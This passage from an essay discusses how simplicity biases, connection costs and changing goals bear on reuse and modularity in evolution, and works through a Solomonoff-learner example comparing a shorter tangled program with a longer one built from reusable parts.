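A symmetric shape can use the same kind of tile in many places, so this is a clear case of simplicity producing reuse under a fixed goal. Johnston and colleagues didn't show that simplicity also produces modules, but they suggest that simple parts may be more robust and so freer to take on new functions, which could make modularity easier to evolve. *Algorithmically probable mutations reproduce aspects of evolution* (Hernández-Orozco, Kiani and Zenil, 2018) goes further, reporting that modularity can evolve when mutations are biased towards simple outcomes, because such mutations preserve structures that have already appeared.

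Most of these findings are compatible if reuse and modularity have different causes. A bias towards simplicity can make a form repeat the same part, while a connection cost or several competing demands can keep its parts separate. The findings conflict on how reliable each cause is. Alternating goals produced modules in some simulations and not in others, and lower connection costs led to more modularity in the retina networks but not in the forecasting ones.

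### Short programs and lasting libraries

The shortest program for past data may not contain the best library for future tasks. Suppose two programs both reproduce all the data seen so far, but the one with reusable parts is 20 bits longer. If those parts save 5 bits on each new task, the longer program is better overall if there are more than four new tasks. A search for the shortest program for past data ignores these savings, while prospective compression includes them if the learner expects enough similar tasks.

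A Solomonoff learner uses both programs and gives each a weight. At first, the tangled program has about a million (2^20) times as much weight as the tidy one. Each new task multiplies the tidy program's relative weight by 32 (2^5). The weights are equal after four tasks, and after eight the tidy program has about a million times as much weight. If these are the only two candidates, the learner's total loss on the new tasks exceeds the tidy program's by at most about 20 bits.

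The learner therefore meets the demand for good performance on later tasks, if performance is measured by its loss on them. It doesn't need modules to do this, because it never has to repair a program. A tangled program that described the new tasks as briefly as the tidy one would keep its 20-bit advantage indefinitely.

Changing tasks are also just more data for this learner. If tasks come in groups of four that share a piece, a program that includes this rule can describe the sequence more briefly once there are enough groups. It can then predict that a piece from the first task in a group will return in the next three. So a learner can prepare for future tasks by compressing past ones, if it compresses their order as well as their solutions.

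The retrospective model in the pattern-building study compressed only the solutions, so the study is good evidence against that kind of library learning as an account of human behaviour, but not against compression of the past in general. A model that also searched for regularities in the order of the tasks might have saved the same helpers people did.

People can't keep every possible program in mind, so they have to choose a few parts before they know the next task. Evolution is also limited, because selection can act only on the variants a population contains. For such learners, a well-organized library of parts can be worth a somewhat longer program, even if a Solomonoff learner would do well without committing to one library.
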